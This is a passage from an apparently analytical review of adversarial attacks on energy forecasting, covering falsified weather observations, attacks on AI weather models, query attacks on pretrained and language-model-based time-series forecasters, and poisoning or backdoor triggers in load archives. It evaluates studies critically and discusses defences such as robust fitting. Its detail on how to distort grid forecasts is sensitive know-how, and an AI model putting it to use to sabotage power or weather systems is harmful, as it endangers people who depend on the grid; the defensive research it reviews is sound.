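where $P_0$ is normal demand, $t_0$ the time of reconnection, $a$ the size of the surge and $\tau$ how long it takes to fade. For homes in the morning they use $a$ = 1.33 and $\tau$ = 11.5 minutes. A street that normally uses 100 kilowatts would take 233 at first, 149 after 11.5 minutes and about 110 after half an hour.

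The researchers attacked the load forecasts at seven nodes. Each forecast uses 72 hours of data with four weather variables per hour, or 288 weather values in total, and the attack changes only the few with the most influence. The table shows the smallest number of changed values that made a stage fail. The load figures seem to come from a run with eight changed values.

| Microgrid | Changed values | Planned load (kW) | Actual load (kW) | Gap | Demand left without power |
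|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | – | – | – | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3,004 | 3,013 | 0.3% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,469 | 1,475 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2,822 | 2,844 | 0.8% | 81.0% |

An ordinary gradient attack that changed 72 values stopped microgrids 2 and 4 but not microgrid 3, so the number of falsified values does not reliably indicate the damage. The ordinary attack may have changed only one weather variable, since the input covers 72 hours, while the other attack could choose among four. This may explain part of the difference.

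The gaps between planned and actual load are tiny, but they matter because most generators in the model deliver a fixed output during restoration. A single battery or solar unit in each microgrid has to cover any difference, and from the second stage on, the model limits how fast that unit can change its output. Microgrid 4 coped with a 3% gap in its first stage, before this limit applied, but failed with a gap of 0.8% in the second.

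The study's main weakness is its assumption that forecasts are accurate without an attack. The best Swiss model had an average error of 1.5%, and forecasts for a few streets are usually much worse than forecasts for a country, so a restoration plan that fails at an error of 0.8% would often fail with unaltered data. The test also apparently gives operators no way to respond, for example by leaving one building disconnected for a while. The test is better evidence that restoration plans need spare capacity at every stage than that false weather data are an effective way to sabotage them.

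### When a larger error does less harm

Kortmann and Cramer (July 2026) studied industrial demand response, in which a factory shifts production to the hours when it expects electricity to be cheap. They trained a neural network to predict the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. They then falsified these inputs and had a scheduling program plan production using the resulting price forecasts.

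The first of two attacks tested pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original value. The second, the mirror attack, pulled it toward a reversed version of the day's prices, with high prices where the model had predicted low ones. The first attack caused two to three times as much forecast error, but the mirror attack cost the factory more.

For example, a factory might need 20 megawatt-hours, split between night and evening, and have to buy between 5 and 15 in each period. The true prices are €50 at night and €90 in the evening.

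| Price forecast (night / evening) | Mean absolute error | Bought at night | Bought in the evening | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 / €90 (correct) | €0 | 15 MWh | 5 MWh | €1,200 |
| €110 / €150 (both too high) | €60 | 15 MWh | 5 MWh | €1,200 |
| €72 / €68 (order reversed) | €22 | 5 MWh | 15 MWh | €1,600 |

The forecast with the largest error costs nothing, because night still looks cheaper than evening. In general, if every price forecast is wrong by the same amount $k$ and the factory has to buy a fixed total $E$, the expected cost of any schedule changes by

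$$\sum_t (P_t + k)\,p_t - \sum_t P_t\,p_t = k\sum_t p_t = kE$$

where $P_t$ is the price and $p_t$ the amount bought in hour $t$. All schedules become more expensive by the same amount, so the cheapest one stays the cheapest. The reversed forecast has a smaller error but changes the order of the prices. The factory then pays €200 more than if it had ignored prices and bought 10 megawatt-hours in each period.

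Kortmann and Cramer simulated four kinds of electrolysis plant in November 2024. The table compares each plant's savings from demand response with how much the mirror attack reduced them. The limit ε is in units of roughly one standard deviation of each input.

| Plant | Savings without attack | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
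| Aluminum | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At the smaller limit, all four plants kept between 93% and 96% of their savings, and a simplified model plant with adjustable flexibility kept about 90%. At the larger limit, most of the savings disappeared, and the aluminum plant would have been better off running at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer consider changes above 0.1 easy for a person to spot, but they judged this from plots and did not test it with operators or detection software.

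In summer, solar power makes midday electricity so reliably cheap that the attack could not reverse the day's prices, and the model plant still saved money at ε = 0.5. In winter, the same attack reduced the plant's savings to about zero.

These results are reassuring for factories, but they don't contradict the Swiss ones, because a grid operator that misjudges demand may run out of power, whereas a factory that misjudges prices loses some money. The mirror attack is also simple, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that attacks more closely tailored to the scheduling problem could do more harm. However, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the price model, which few real attackers would have. The manipulated inputs included demand forecasts, but the largest changes were in the solar and onshore wind forecasts, so the study does not show what false demand forecasts alone would do.

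### MAPE as a measure of harm

Which errors are harmful depends on the decision. If a forecast is too low by the same amount all day, a grid operator may schedule too few power stations. The same kind of error in a price forecast does nothing to the factory. What counts in both cases is the decision loss, the extra cost of acting on the forecast instead of the true values:

$$\text{decision loss} = C\big(a(\hat{y}),\,y\big) - C\big(a(y),\,y\big)$$

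Here $a(\hat{y})$ is the decision based on the forecast, $a(y)$ the decision based on the true values, and $C$ the cost of a decision once the true values are known. In the example with four power stations, the forecasts of 900 and 1,100 megawatts have the same percentage error but very different decision losses.

Forecasts can differ this way without any attack. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth combined two wind forecasts in several ways for a simulated grid. One combination had a slightly higher root mean squared error than another (0.382 against 0.379) but saved about $33,000 a day, or 1.8% of operating costs. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar reversal for solar power when promising too much costs more than promising too little.

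If each missing megawatt costs $c_u$ and each surplus megawatt $c_o$, the cheapest forecast $F$ is the one that demand $D$ stays below with probability

$$P(D \le F) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

If a missing megawatt costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the operator should plan for a level that demand exceeds only 10% of the time. That plan would have a worse MAPE than a forecast of typical demand, but it would give some protection against an attack that lowers the forecast.

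Hong and Lee propose measures that account for the direction of forecast errors. One is the extra capacity an operator would need to cover all but the worst 0.5% of cases. They tested several neural networks on California data from 2023 to 2025. Two of them had almost the same MAPE at 24 hours ahead, 3.84% and 3.86%, but the first, which tended to forecast too low, required 17.45% extra capacity, while the second, which tended to forecast too high, required 12.75%.

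The extra capacity a model needs can also be a misleading measure. When Hong and Lee retrained another model to avoid underestimates, this figure fell from 28.7% to 13.8%, but the model's forecasts went from 109 megawatts too high on average to 1,862. They call this "fake safety." An attacker who inflated a utility's forecasts would also lower this figure while raising the utility's costs, though the inflation would show up in the average signed error.

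The effect of an attack on costs also depends on the time of day. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* (2022), simulated attacks on a model with Texas grid data raised costs in most hours but lowered them in some. The most vulnerable hours were mainly between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., when demand and prices are high. Because demand is high in those hours, MAPE gives each megawatt of error less weight.

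Grid operators still mostly judge their forecasts by MAPE, according to S&P Global. It quotes an expert named Silverstein, who calls this "wholly inappropriate" because "what matters is not the mean but the misses." The same objection applies to attack studies. The rise in MAPE from about 1.6% to 12% in the Swiss test shows that the models are sensitive to false temperatures. To learn what that would cost, a utility has to run its own scheduling program with true forecasts, forecasts with random errors and attacked forecasts, then compare the costs and the hours of unmet demand.

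## Manipulated observations in weather forecasting

The Swiss researchers fed false temperatures directly into a load model. Utilities that buy forecasts from the same weather service share its errors, so one wrong weather forecast can distort many demand forecasts at once. Suppose each of ten neighboring power companies typically misjudges demand by 50 megawatts. If their errors are independent, their combined forecast is typically off by 50 × √10, or about 158 megawatts. If all ten rely on the same false temperature and err in the same direction, the combined forecast is off by 500 megawatts, and none of them has spare power to sell to the others.

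### How observations become a forecast

A global weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere at every point of a grid. Observations rarely fall exactly on grid points, and all of them contain errors. Weather services therefore combine them with a short-range forecast made from earlier observations, a step called data assimilation. For a single temperature, the calculation is

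$$x_a = x_b + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}\,(y - x_b)$$

where $x_b$ is the short-range forecast (the "background"), $y$ the observation, $x_a$ the resulting estimate, and $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ the typical errors of the background and the observation.

If the background is 20 °C and a falsified station reports 24 °C, each with a typical error of 1 °C, the estimate is 22 °C. If ten other equally reliable stations nearby correctly report 20 °C, the false reading is one of twelve equally weighted values, and the estimate is 20.3 °C. Heating a single thermometer, as alleged in Paris, can decide a bet but would hardly change a global forecast, for which satellites supply nearly 90% of the data.

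Physical weather models then forecast the weather by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, which requires a supercomputer. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and can produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. Google's GenCast, for example, uses the two most recent states, 12 hours apart, to turn random noise into the next state in 40 steps. It then uses its own output to predict the state after that. Repeating the process with different noise gives a range of forecasts.

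Most AI weather models still get their starting state from data assimilation. They are easier to attack than physical models because they are neural networks, so standard software can compute their gradients.

### False heat, wind and rain

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, which they considered the best AI weather model at the time. They drew 100 cities from the world's 1,000 largest population centers, chose a random date in 2022 for each, and tried to produce false forecasts of extreme weather two days ahead. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than 99% of past yearly maximums, averaged over the globe. They assumed white-box access, which is realistic because developers usually publish the parameters of leading AI weather models.

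| False event | Added noise needed for an extreme | Detection rate at that level | Change at the highest noise level (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | about 0.08% | 2.96% | +24.6 °C |
| Wind | about 0.08% | 3.07% | +30.7 m/s |
| Rain | below 0.05% | 0.20% | +221 mm in 12 hours |

The percentages are easy to misread. The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the experiments altered values across the whole grid, which holds more than five million values per state. The percentage is the increase in the overall noise. Because variances add, an increase by a share $p$ requires added noise with a spread of

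$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{2p}\;\sigma_b$$

For $p$ = 0.08%, the attack typically changes each starting value by 4% of its normal error. If the starting temperatures are normally off by about 1 °C, that is a change of 0.04 °C. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but this interpretation fits its detection results.

Such tiny changes can produce a false heat wave forecast because they all push the forecast in the same direction. In the linear example with 60 inputs, this made the changes almost 8 times as effective as random errors. With millions of inputs, the factor could be in the hundreds or thousands. This is only a rough estimate because GenCast is not linear.

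The attack could also hide real events. It removed the extreme temperatures of the 2006 European heat wave from a forecast made two and a half days ahead. But the altered forecast was too cold, with 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question in a heat wave. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a specific temperature. They also erased the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from a forecast and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. These three selected cases show that hiding an event is possible, but not how often it would work.

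### The detection test

The researchers tested whether a weather service could detect the attack, assuming that the normal noise is constant and that the defender knows its exact size, an advantage no real service has. Under these assumptions, altered observations raise the total variance from $\sigma_b^2$ to $\sigma_b^2 + \varepsilon^2$, and a chi-square test checks whether the variance is higher than $\sigma_b^2$. Even so, the test detected the attack only about 3% of the time for heat and wind, and less often for rain.

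Those rates apply only to the smallest attack that produces an extreme forecast. The changes in the last column of the table took at least three times as much added noise and would be easier to detect. Two older attack methods needed more noise to reach the same extremes, and the test detected them at least 95% of the time in five of six cases.

The test also measures only the amount of noise, not its pattern. Wind, pressure and temperature depend on one another, but the attack did not have to preserve those relations. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a check for physical consistency might work better, although ordinary measurement errors also break these relations. Their result rules out only one simple test under favorable conditions, so it does not fully support their conclusion that statistical detection is not a viable defense.

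They argue that large-scale deployment of AI weather models should wait until the data sources can be fully trusted. They also consider it insufficient to check extreme AI forecasts against a physical model. An attack that hides a storm produces no extreme forecast to check, and if the two models disagree, the AI model may be the better one. This objection is weaker for a utility that compares both forecasts every day, because it can keep an extra power station ready without knowing which forecast is wrong.

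### Changing the forecast for one city

In *FABLE* (2025), Deng, Galib and colleagues tried to change the forecast for one place without changing it elsewhere. They used daily temperature and rainfall on a grid of 1,320 points across North America, and six-hourly temperature and solar radiation on a coarse global grid of 2,048 points. They tested CLCRN, a research model, and a simplified version of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia. For temperature, they aimed for a false forecast 9 to 10 °C above or below the original.

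The researchers measured closeness as the average change to the inputs. For spatial realism they used Moran's I, which shows how closely neighboring points resemble each other:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of points, $\bar{x}$ the average of their values, $w_{ij}$ a weight that is larger for points close together, and $W$ the sum of the weights. Suppose four stations in a row report 20, 21, 22 and 23 °C, and only direct neighbors count, with a weight of 1. Then $I$ is 0.33. If someone raises the second reading to 24 °C, $I$ drops to −0.70, because a warm station now stands between two cooler ones. The smaller the change in $I$, the more natural the altered map looks. A similar measure compares each point with its own earlier values.

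The table compares FABLE with random noise and with ALA, an earlier gradient method. Each error measures how far the altered forecast was from the attacker's target, summed over all affected points in standardized units.

| Method | Average change to global temperatures | Temperature error at the target | Temperature error elsewhere | Rain error at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.18 °C | 3.0 | 21.6 | 69.4 |
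| ALA | 0.44 °C | 0.6 | 14.5 | 63.0 |
| Random noise | 3.6 °C | 37.6 | 6,237 | 69.0 |

FABLE needed the smallest changes, but it was less accurate than ALA on global temperature, both at the target and elsewhere. The paper's claim that FABLE consistently disturbed other places less is true for the other three datasets but not for global temperature. For rain, FABLE came no closer to its target than random noise did. The evidence for precise local attacks is therefore much better for temperature than for rain.

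The small averages can also include large changes at single points. The limit for any one value was 2.5 standard deviations, or about 53 °C in the global temperature data. A weather service that checks individual values would reject a change close to that size.

The researchers also tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors on the global temperature data. Isolation Forest caught 95% of FABLE's altered inputs, but about a third of its alarms were false. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the detector flagged about half of the clean ones, which would be too many for daily use. The other two detectors caught 53% and 7% of the altered inputs.

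Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also steered FourCastNet toward chosen forecasts with small changes to its starting state, so the weakness is not limited to GenCast's design. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) examines how five AI models respond to random noise in their inputs, which is useful for judging stability. But in the FABLE experiments, random changes twenty times as large as the chosen ones left the forecast much further from the temperature target than the chosen ones did, so a model may do well in random-noise tests and still be open to attack.

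### Would it work on a real weather service?

All these attacks change the gridded inputs directly, after data assimilation. A real attacker would have to falsify observations and predict how assimilation would process them. Imgrund and colleagues limit the added noise to what they think one satellite could contribute. They base this limit on the roughly 100 satellites that feed the system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), each of which accounts for about 1% of the observation error on average. This supports the amount of noise but not its pattern, because the attack needs particular changes to many variables worldwide, and none of these studies shows that false data from one satellite could produce them.

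Data assimilation may become less of an obstacle to attackers. ECMWF is exploring AI models that forecast directly from observations without it. An attacker who had such a model could calculate how each observation affects the forecast.

Timing is another difficulty. Weather services issue new forecasts several times a day, so an attacker would have to keep falsifying data until the utility makes its decision. In California's day-ahead market, the utility decides about 30 hours before the next day's afternoon peak. The GenCast attack had two days to take effect, and small changes would probably grow less in 30 hours. The attacker would also need to know the forecast's starting state in advance. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using a prediction of that state, but their experiments appear to use the actual one.

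Quality control at weather services compares observations with earlier values, neighboring observations and the short-range forecast. These checks are designed to find broken instruments and transmission errors, so they are good at catching a reading that is 10 °C too high but poor at catching thousands that are each slightly off. *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an op-ed co-written by a scientist working on ECMWF's AI model, describes tampering with one station as usually detectable and small coordinated changes at many stations as a problem for existing checks. Careful checks can take hours or days, but forecasts have to go out on time. The op-ed nevertheless describes the risks as relatively manageable for now.

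The most detailed reply to the GenCast study is *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026). The technology company Eviden wrote it under contract with ECMWF. ECMWF staff reviewed the report, but it does not represent ECMWF's official position. The report stresses that attacks on AI weather models are known only from theoretical studies and would usually require a breach of satellites, data links or computing centers. It recommends protecting the data and monitoring it for anomalies, and does not call for a delay.

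Mahendran and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy of training a model on manipulated examples would work well in weather forecasting. An image recognition model should still recognize a cat in a slightly altered picture, but a small difference in the atmosphere today can decide whether a storm forms, so a weather model that ignores small differences would forecast worse.

They also consider attacks on physical models impractical because of the cost and time needed to find the right changes. That may be too optimistic. As they explain elsewhere in the paper, meteorologists have long used adjoint models, which work backward through a physical forecast to calculate how sensitive it is to its inputs. A state with its own weather service would have the expertise to use them. Physical models are probably harder to attack than AI models, but a utility should not assume they are immune.

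Running several models gives more protection, since an attack designed for one may fail on another. Suppose three models predict 31, 32 and 33 °C, and an attack lowers the last forecast to 23 °C. The average falls from 32 to 28.7 °C, but the median falls only from 32 to 31 °C. Using several models helps less if they all start from the same manipulated state. Even separate weather services can be affected by the same manipulated observations, because they share many satellites.

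### From the weather forecast to the demand forecast

None of these weather studies examines how a manipulated forecast affects a utility's demand model. Deng and colleagues leave effects on users of the forecast to future work, and Imgrund and colleagues examine only the effect on the weather map. The Swiss study covers only the later step, from false temperatures to the load forecast.

Multiplying the temperature errors in the GenCast study by the load error per degree in the Swiss study would be misleading. The Swiss attack could raise the temperature for one city and lower it for another to do the most damage to the load forecast, while a manipulated weather model produces a connected weather pattern that may do less damage per degree. But a much smaller error than the extremes in the GenCast study could mislead a utility. The power company whose demand rises by 30 megawatts per degree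 above 22 °C would underestimate demand by 150 megawatts if the forecast showed 25 °C on a 30 °C day, and a forecast of 25 °C would not seem unusual in summer.

A useful next experiment would target such ordinary temperatures. Researchers could falsify observations before data assimilation, run the weather model, and pass its output through the local corrections and demand models of several utilities. They would learn how much of the error survives each step and whether the utilities' forecasts fail together.

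## Pretrained forecasting models and attackers with limited access

Utilities that use the same pretrained forecasting model share its weaknesses, and an attacker may be able to study that model without access to any of the utilities' systems.

In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on energy data. TimeGPT runs on servers operated by its provider, Nixtla. A customer sends recent readings and gets back a forecast. Google's TimesFM was trained on 100 billion data points, and anyone can download it. TimeLLM uses a small trained layer to convert readings into a form that an existing language model can process. Ma and colleagues describe rapid adoption in the energy sector but do not name a utility that relies on one of these models.

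### What a shared model changes

A utility that trains its own LSTM can keep the parameters secret, but if it uses TimesFM unchanged, an attacker can download the same parameters and get white-box access to the model without breaking into any system.

The tests by Su and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a model secret. On electricity consumption data, their strongest attack raised the mean squared error of four neural networks by an average of 25.7% when the attacker knew the model, and by 8.0% when the attack was developed on a different model. These networks were not pretrained, so the figures for TimesFM could be quite different. A utility could also train a public model further on its own data, so that the model's parameters no longer match the public ones, but none of these studies tests how much that helps.

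TimeGPT's parameters are secret, but anyone can subscribe. Limiting queries protects a model that only the utility can use, but it does little here because the attacker can query TimeGPT from a separate account. Zhang and colleagues capped their attack at 500 queries, which would cost about $5 at the rate Ma and colleagues paid ($99 a month for 10,000 queries). *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports a method that needs far fewer queries for a comparable effect. The utility's recent readings are probably harder to get than access to the model, which is a good reason to keep them confidential.

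The utility also has fewer ways to fix a weakness. It cannot retrain TimeGPT, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* that adding defenses to such a model afterwards often takes months of computation. The utility therefore needs protection outside the model, such as a detector that checks the readings before the model uses them.

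Pretrained models have one security advantage. If a utility uses one without local training, false readings in its archive do not affect the model's parameters. A false reading affects forecasts only while it is in the input window, which covered 20 or 30 days in the TimeGPT tests. However, the utility has to trust the provider's training data, which it usually cannot inspect.

### Attacks by query

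Liu and colleagues developed directional gradient approximation (DGA), which Ma and colleagues describe as the first attack designed for this kind of model. The attacker can query the model but does not know its parameters, its training data or the true future values. DGA makes a small random change to the readings, compares the forecasts with and without it, and estimates how to alter the readings so that the forecast resembles random noise.

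The researchers tested eight models on five datasets. Each model read 96 values and predicted the next 48. The changes to the input values were 2% of a dataset's average value. The table shows how much the mean absolute error rose with random noise of the same size and with DGA. GPT-4, a general language model, received the readings as strings of digits and continued the sequence. iTransformer is an ordinary neural network trained on each dataset.

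| Model | Transformers 1: noise / DGA | Transformers 2: noise / DGA | Road traffic: noise / DGA | Weather: noise / DGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 1% / 3% | 1% / 5% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 65% |
| TimeLLM | 14% / 23% | −2% / 22% | 21% / 31% | −3% / 53% |
| GPT-4 | 5% / 15% | 13% / 22% | 11% / 56% | 6% / 27% |
| iTransformer | −1% / 4% | 2% / 4% | 2% / 4% | 19% / 23% |

DGA harmed forecasts more than noise did in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. But the difference was often small, and neither had much effect on TimeGPT on three of the four datasets shown.

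Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on language models are generally less robust than ordinary forecasting models. In this table, that holds for TimeLLM and GPT-4. TimeGPT did about as well as iTransformer on the transformer data but much worse on the weather data, so it is hard to generalize about pretrained models. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Stronger query attacks than DGA may be possible. As written, the published formula uses a single random trial, which shows only whether that change or its reverse works better. In the linear example with 60 equal weights, this would shift the forecast by about 0.004, the same as typical random errors, but always in the direction the attacker wants. An attacker who knew all the weights could shift it by 0.03. A model that withstands DGA may therefore still be vulnerable to a better attack.

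### Tests on electricity demand

None of those five datasets tests a utility's demand forecast. Ma and colleagues came closer by applying DGA to hourly electricity consumption in northern Illinois and Romania. The table shows the mean absolute error before and after the attack.

| Model | Northern Illinois | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0.282 → 0.448 (+59%) | 0.154 → 0.423 (+175%) |
| TimeLLM | 0.480 → 0.555 (+16%) | 0.403 → 0.534 (+33%) |
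| TimesFM | 0.257 → 0.425 (+65%) | 0.208 → 0.397 (+91%) |

TimeLLM appears the most robust only because it was already inaccurate without an attack. In Illinois, its error without an attack was higher than the other two models' errors under attack, even though it forecast only 24 hours ahead and they forecast 48.

The increases are much larger than most of those in the earlier test, but the changes to the readings were probably much larger too. The paper gives the size of these changes as 0.2, without a unit. If the errors are in the same unit, only one of the six rose by more than 0.2. Simply adding 0.2 to every reading could shift the forecasts by a similar amount, since a good forecaster roughly preserves the level of its inputs. Ma and colleagues do not compare DGA with random noise or with a constant offset, which would be the tougher of the two comparisons.

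They also attacked TimesFM on the Illinois data with full knowledge of its parameters. The error rose by 108% with the fast gradient sign method and by 159% with projected gradient descent, compared with 65% for DGA. Part of the difference may come from the attacks' goals, since the gradient attacks pushed the forecast toward a fixed value and DGA pushed it toward noise. Still, the results suggest that publishing a model's parameters makes attacks on it more damaging. Repeated steps were much more effective than a single step here, although they hardly helped on the Spanish water model. A utility that tests TimesFM with the single-step method alone would therefore underestimate the risk.

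Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, assume an attacker who can query the forecaster and controls some of the meters. They measure changes by the relative squared error, which for a true series $x$ and an altered series $x'$ is

$$\text{RSE} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the true series. An RSE of 1 means that the changes are as large as the normal ups and downs of the series.

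For the Illinois data, DGA produced an RSE of 2.42 in the readings, 0.66 in TimesFM's forecasts and 0.83 in TimeLLM's. The readings therefore changed by about 1.6 times their normal variation (the square root of 2.42), and the forecasts by 0.8 to 0.9 times theirs. An operator would probably notice such readings on a chart. A few almost flat stretches of data could have inflated the average, but the reported result is poor evidence that small changes to the readings cause large errors in these models.

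### Acting in real time

An attacker who controls a meter can falsify the readings it is about to send, but not those it has already sent. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which the attacker chooses whether to change data as they arrive. The target model predicts household electricity use one step ahead from minute-by-minute data. The attacker knows the model's parameters and changes the data at fewer than 10% of time steps. On data from 25 homes in the Austin area, the attack produced up to 2.42 times as much error as a baseline.

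The baseline is the error under another attack, not the error without one. That other attack changed a similar share of time steps without selecting which ones. The error counts only the attacked steps.

The choice of when to attack may explain the result. The attack is applied when the model's prediction interval, the range predicted to contain the true value, is unusually wide. A wide interval normally indicates uncertainty, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues call these moments of high confidence. The model's errors would probably be larger at those moments even without an attack. The table shows the root mean squared errors for the Austin homes under the fast gradient sign method.

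| ε | Selected moments | Unselected moments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 | 2.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 | 1.6 |

Tripling ε raises the error at the selected moments by only 12%, so most of that error probably does not come from the attack. Extending the trend back to ε = 0 gives a rough estimate of the error without an attack, about 0.22 at the selected moments and 0.07 at the others. The paper does not report the actual errors without an attack, which would show how much of the error the attack causes.

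An attacker can still increase the harm by choosing when to attack. Many of the selected moments fell in periods of peak demand, when a grid has the least spare capacity. An attacker who has to act in real time can wait for such a period.

### Reaching few readings or few meters

Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, consider it impractical to alter a whole series, so their attack changes only a limited number of time steps. Ma and colleagues tried a version that changed 40% of the readings in each window. TimesFM's error on the Illinois data rose to 0.403, close to the 0.425 it reached when every reading was changed, but the 40% version made larger changes to the readings it altered.

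The linear model shows why. If an attacker can alter only a set $S$ of readings, the largest possible shift is

$$|\Delta\hat{y}| \le \varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|$$

With 60 equal weights and ε = 0.01, altering six readings shifts the forecast by at most 0.003, compared with 0.03 when all 60 are altered. If those six readings carry 70% of the total weight, the maximum shift is 0.021. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models react most to the latest readings, so limiting an attacker to a few time steps offers little protection if the attacker can alter those readings.

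Limiting an attacker to a few meters is more effective when the utility forecasts from the sum of many meters' readings. An attacker who controls the meters of ten out of 1,000 similar households can lower the total by at most 1%, even if all ten report zero consumption. Summing does not protect a district's single inflow meter or a weather station, because the model uses its reading directly.

### Keeping overlapping windows consistent

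As the road traffic tests showed, attacks become much weaker when each reading has to keep the same false value in every window, but they can still do harm. On electricity consumption data, Su and colleagues raised iTransformer's mean squared error by 55.6%, from 0.154 to 0.240, with consistent changes of up to 10% per reading. Without an attack, iTransformer was the most accurate of the four networks, but under attack it fell behind two of the others.

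However, an attacker at a meter could not use this method in real time, because altering a reading requires knowing the data for almost the next eight days. The last window that contains the reading ends 95 hours after it, and the method also uses the true values for the following 96 hours. An attack limited to past data would presumably do less damage, but the researchers did not test one.

The tests also start a new window every hour, so each reading appears in up to 96 windows. A utility that makes one forecast a day from the last 96 hours would use each reading in only four forecasts. An attacker who wants to distort the forecast for a single hot day can choose all the false readings for that forecast and ignore their effect on the others. The need to keep false readings consistent across windows is therefore a much better protection against a long campaign than against an attack on one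 critical day.

None of these tests combines all the limits that an outsider with a falsified meter would face.

| Test | Parameters unknown | True future values unknown | Share of time steps changed | Same false value in every window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | All | No |
| Ma and colleagues, sparse attack | Yes | Yes | 40% | No |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | No | Not stated | Under 10% | Not stated |
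| Su and colleagues | Only in transfer tests | No | All | Yes |

Not every attacker faces all these limits. An intruder in the utility's database, for example, does not have to act in real time.

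## False readings in historical records and long-term planning

When someone falsifies this week's readings, the forecast recovers once true readings fill the input window again. False readings in the archive do more lasting damage because the utility later retrains its model on them along with the true ones. The retrained model then makes wrong forecasts even if every new reading is correct.

Such a poisoning attack can distort forecasts for years. If a utility retrains its model every month on the last two years of data, false readings from one July affect its forecasts for two years. PJM's long-term model uses almost ten years of records, so false readings could affect it for longer. Even after the utility finds and corrects the false values, the forecasts stay wrong until it retrains the model.

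An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a trigger, a pattern in the readings that sets off an abnormal forecast. According to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), accuracy checks rarely reveal the trigger because the model behaves normally until the pattern appears. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a training method meant to exclude poisoned samples. The tests on utility data used a simpler kind of poisoning that distorts forecasts in general.

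### Why a few false loads can move every forecast

Load regressions usually rely on least squares, which picks the weights $w$ that minimize the sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is a past load and $x_i$ the temperature and other inputs for the same hour. Because the errors are squared, a load 300 megawatts away from the fitted line counts 900 times as much as one 10 megawatts away. The line therefore moves toward a few very wrong values and fits the many good ones less closely.

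Take the power company whose demand rises by 30 megawatts for each degree above 22 °C, and suppose demand at 22 °C is 1,000 megawatts. Someone raises a random 10% of the loads in a large archive by 30%. At every temperature, the recorded loads are now 3% too high on average, and so is every forecast. In general, if someone raises a share $q$ of the loads by an average of $p$, the forecast becomes

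$$\hat{y}' \approx (1 + qp)\,\hat{y}$$

False values can do more damage if they are not random. In an archive of ten hot days, one at each degree from 23 to 32 °C, an attacker might raise only the hottest day's load by 30%, from 1,300 to 1,690 megawatts.

| Temperature | Correct forecast (MW) | Random 10% of a large archive raised | Hottest of ten days raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | 1,030 | 1,061 | 973 |
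| 28 °C | 1,180 | 1,215 | 1,230 |
| 32 °C | 1,300 | 1,339 | 1,435 |
| 35 °C | 1,390 | 1,432 | 1,589 |

The slope rises from 30 to 51 megawatts per degree, so the forecasts are too low on mild days and much too high on very hot ones. Minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones would recover the original line despite the false value, because the other nine days lie exactly on it.

### Robust fitting

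Robust methods limit how much any single reading can influence the fit. Jiao, Tang and colleagues, in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, describe a classic one by the statistician Peter Huber. The software fits an ordinary regression, measures how far each load lies from the line, and divides that distance by the typical error. Each load then gets the weight

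$$\psi(e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |e| \le 1.345 \\ 1.345/|e| & \text{if } |e| > 1.345 \end{cases}$$

where $e$ is the scaled distance. The software refits the line with these weights and repeats the process until the result stops changing. If the typical error is 20 megawatts, a load that is 300 megawatts off gets a weight of 0.09. It then pulls on the line no harder than a load that is 27 megawatts off.

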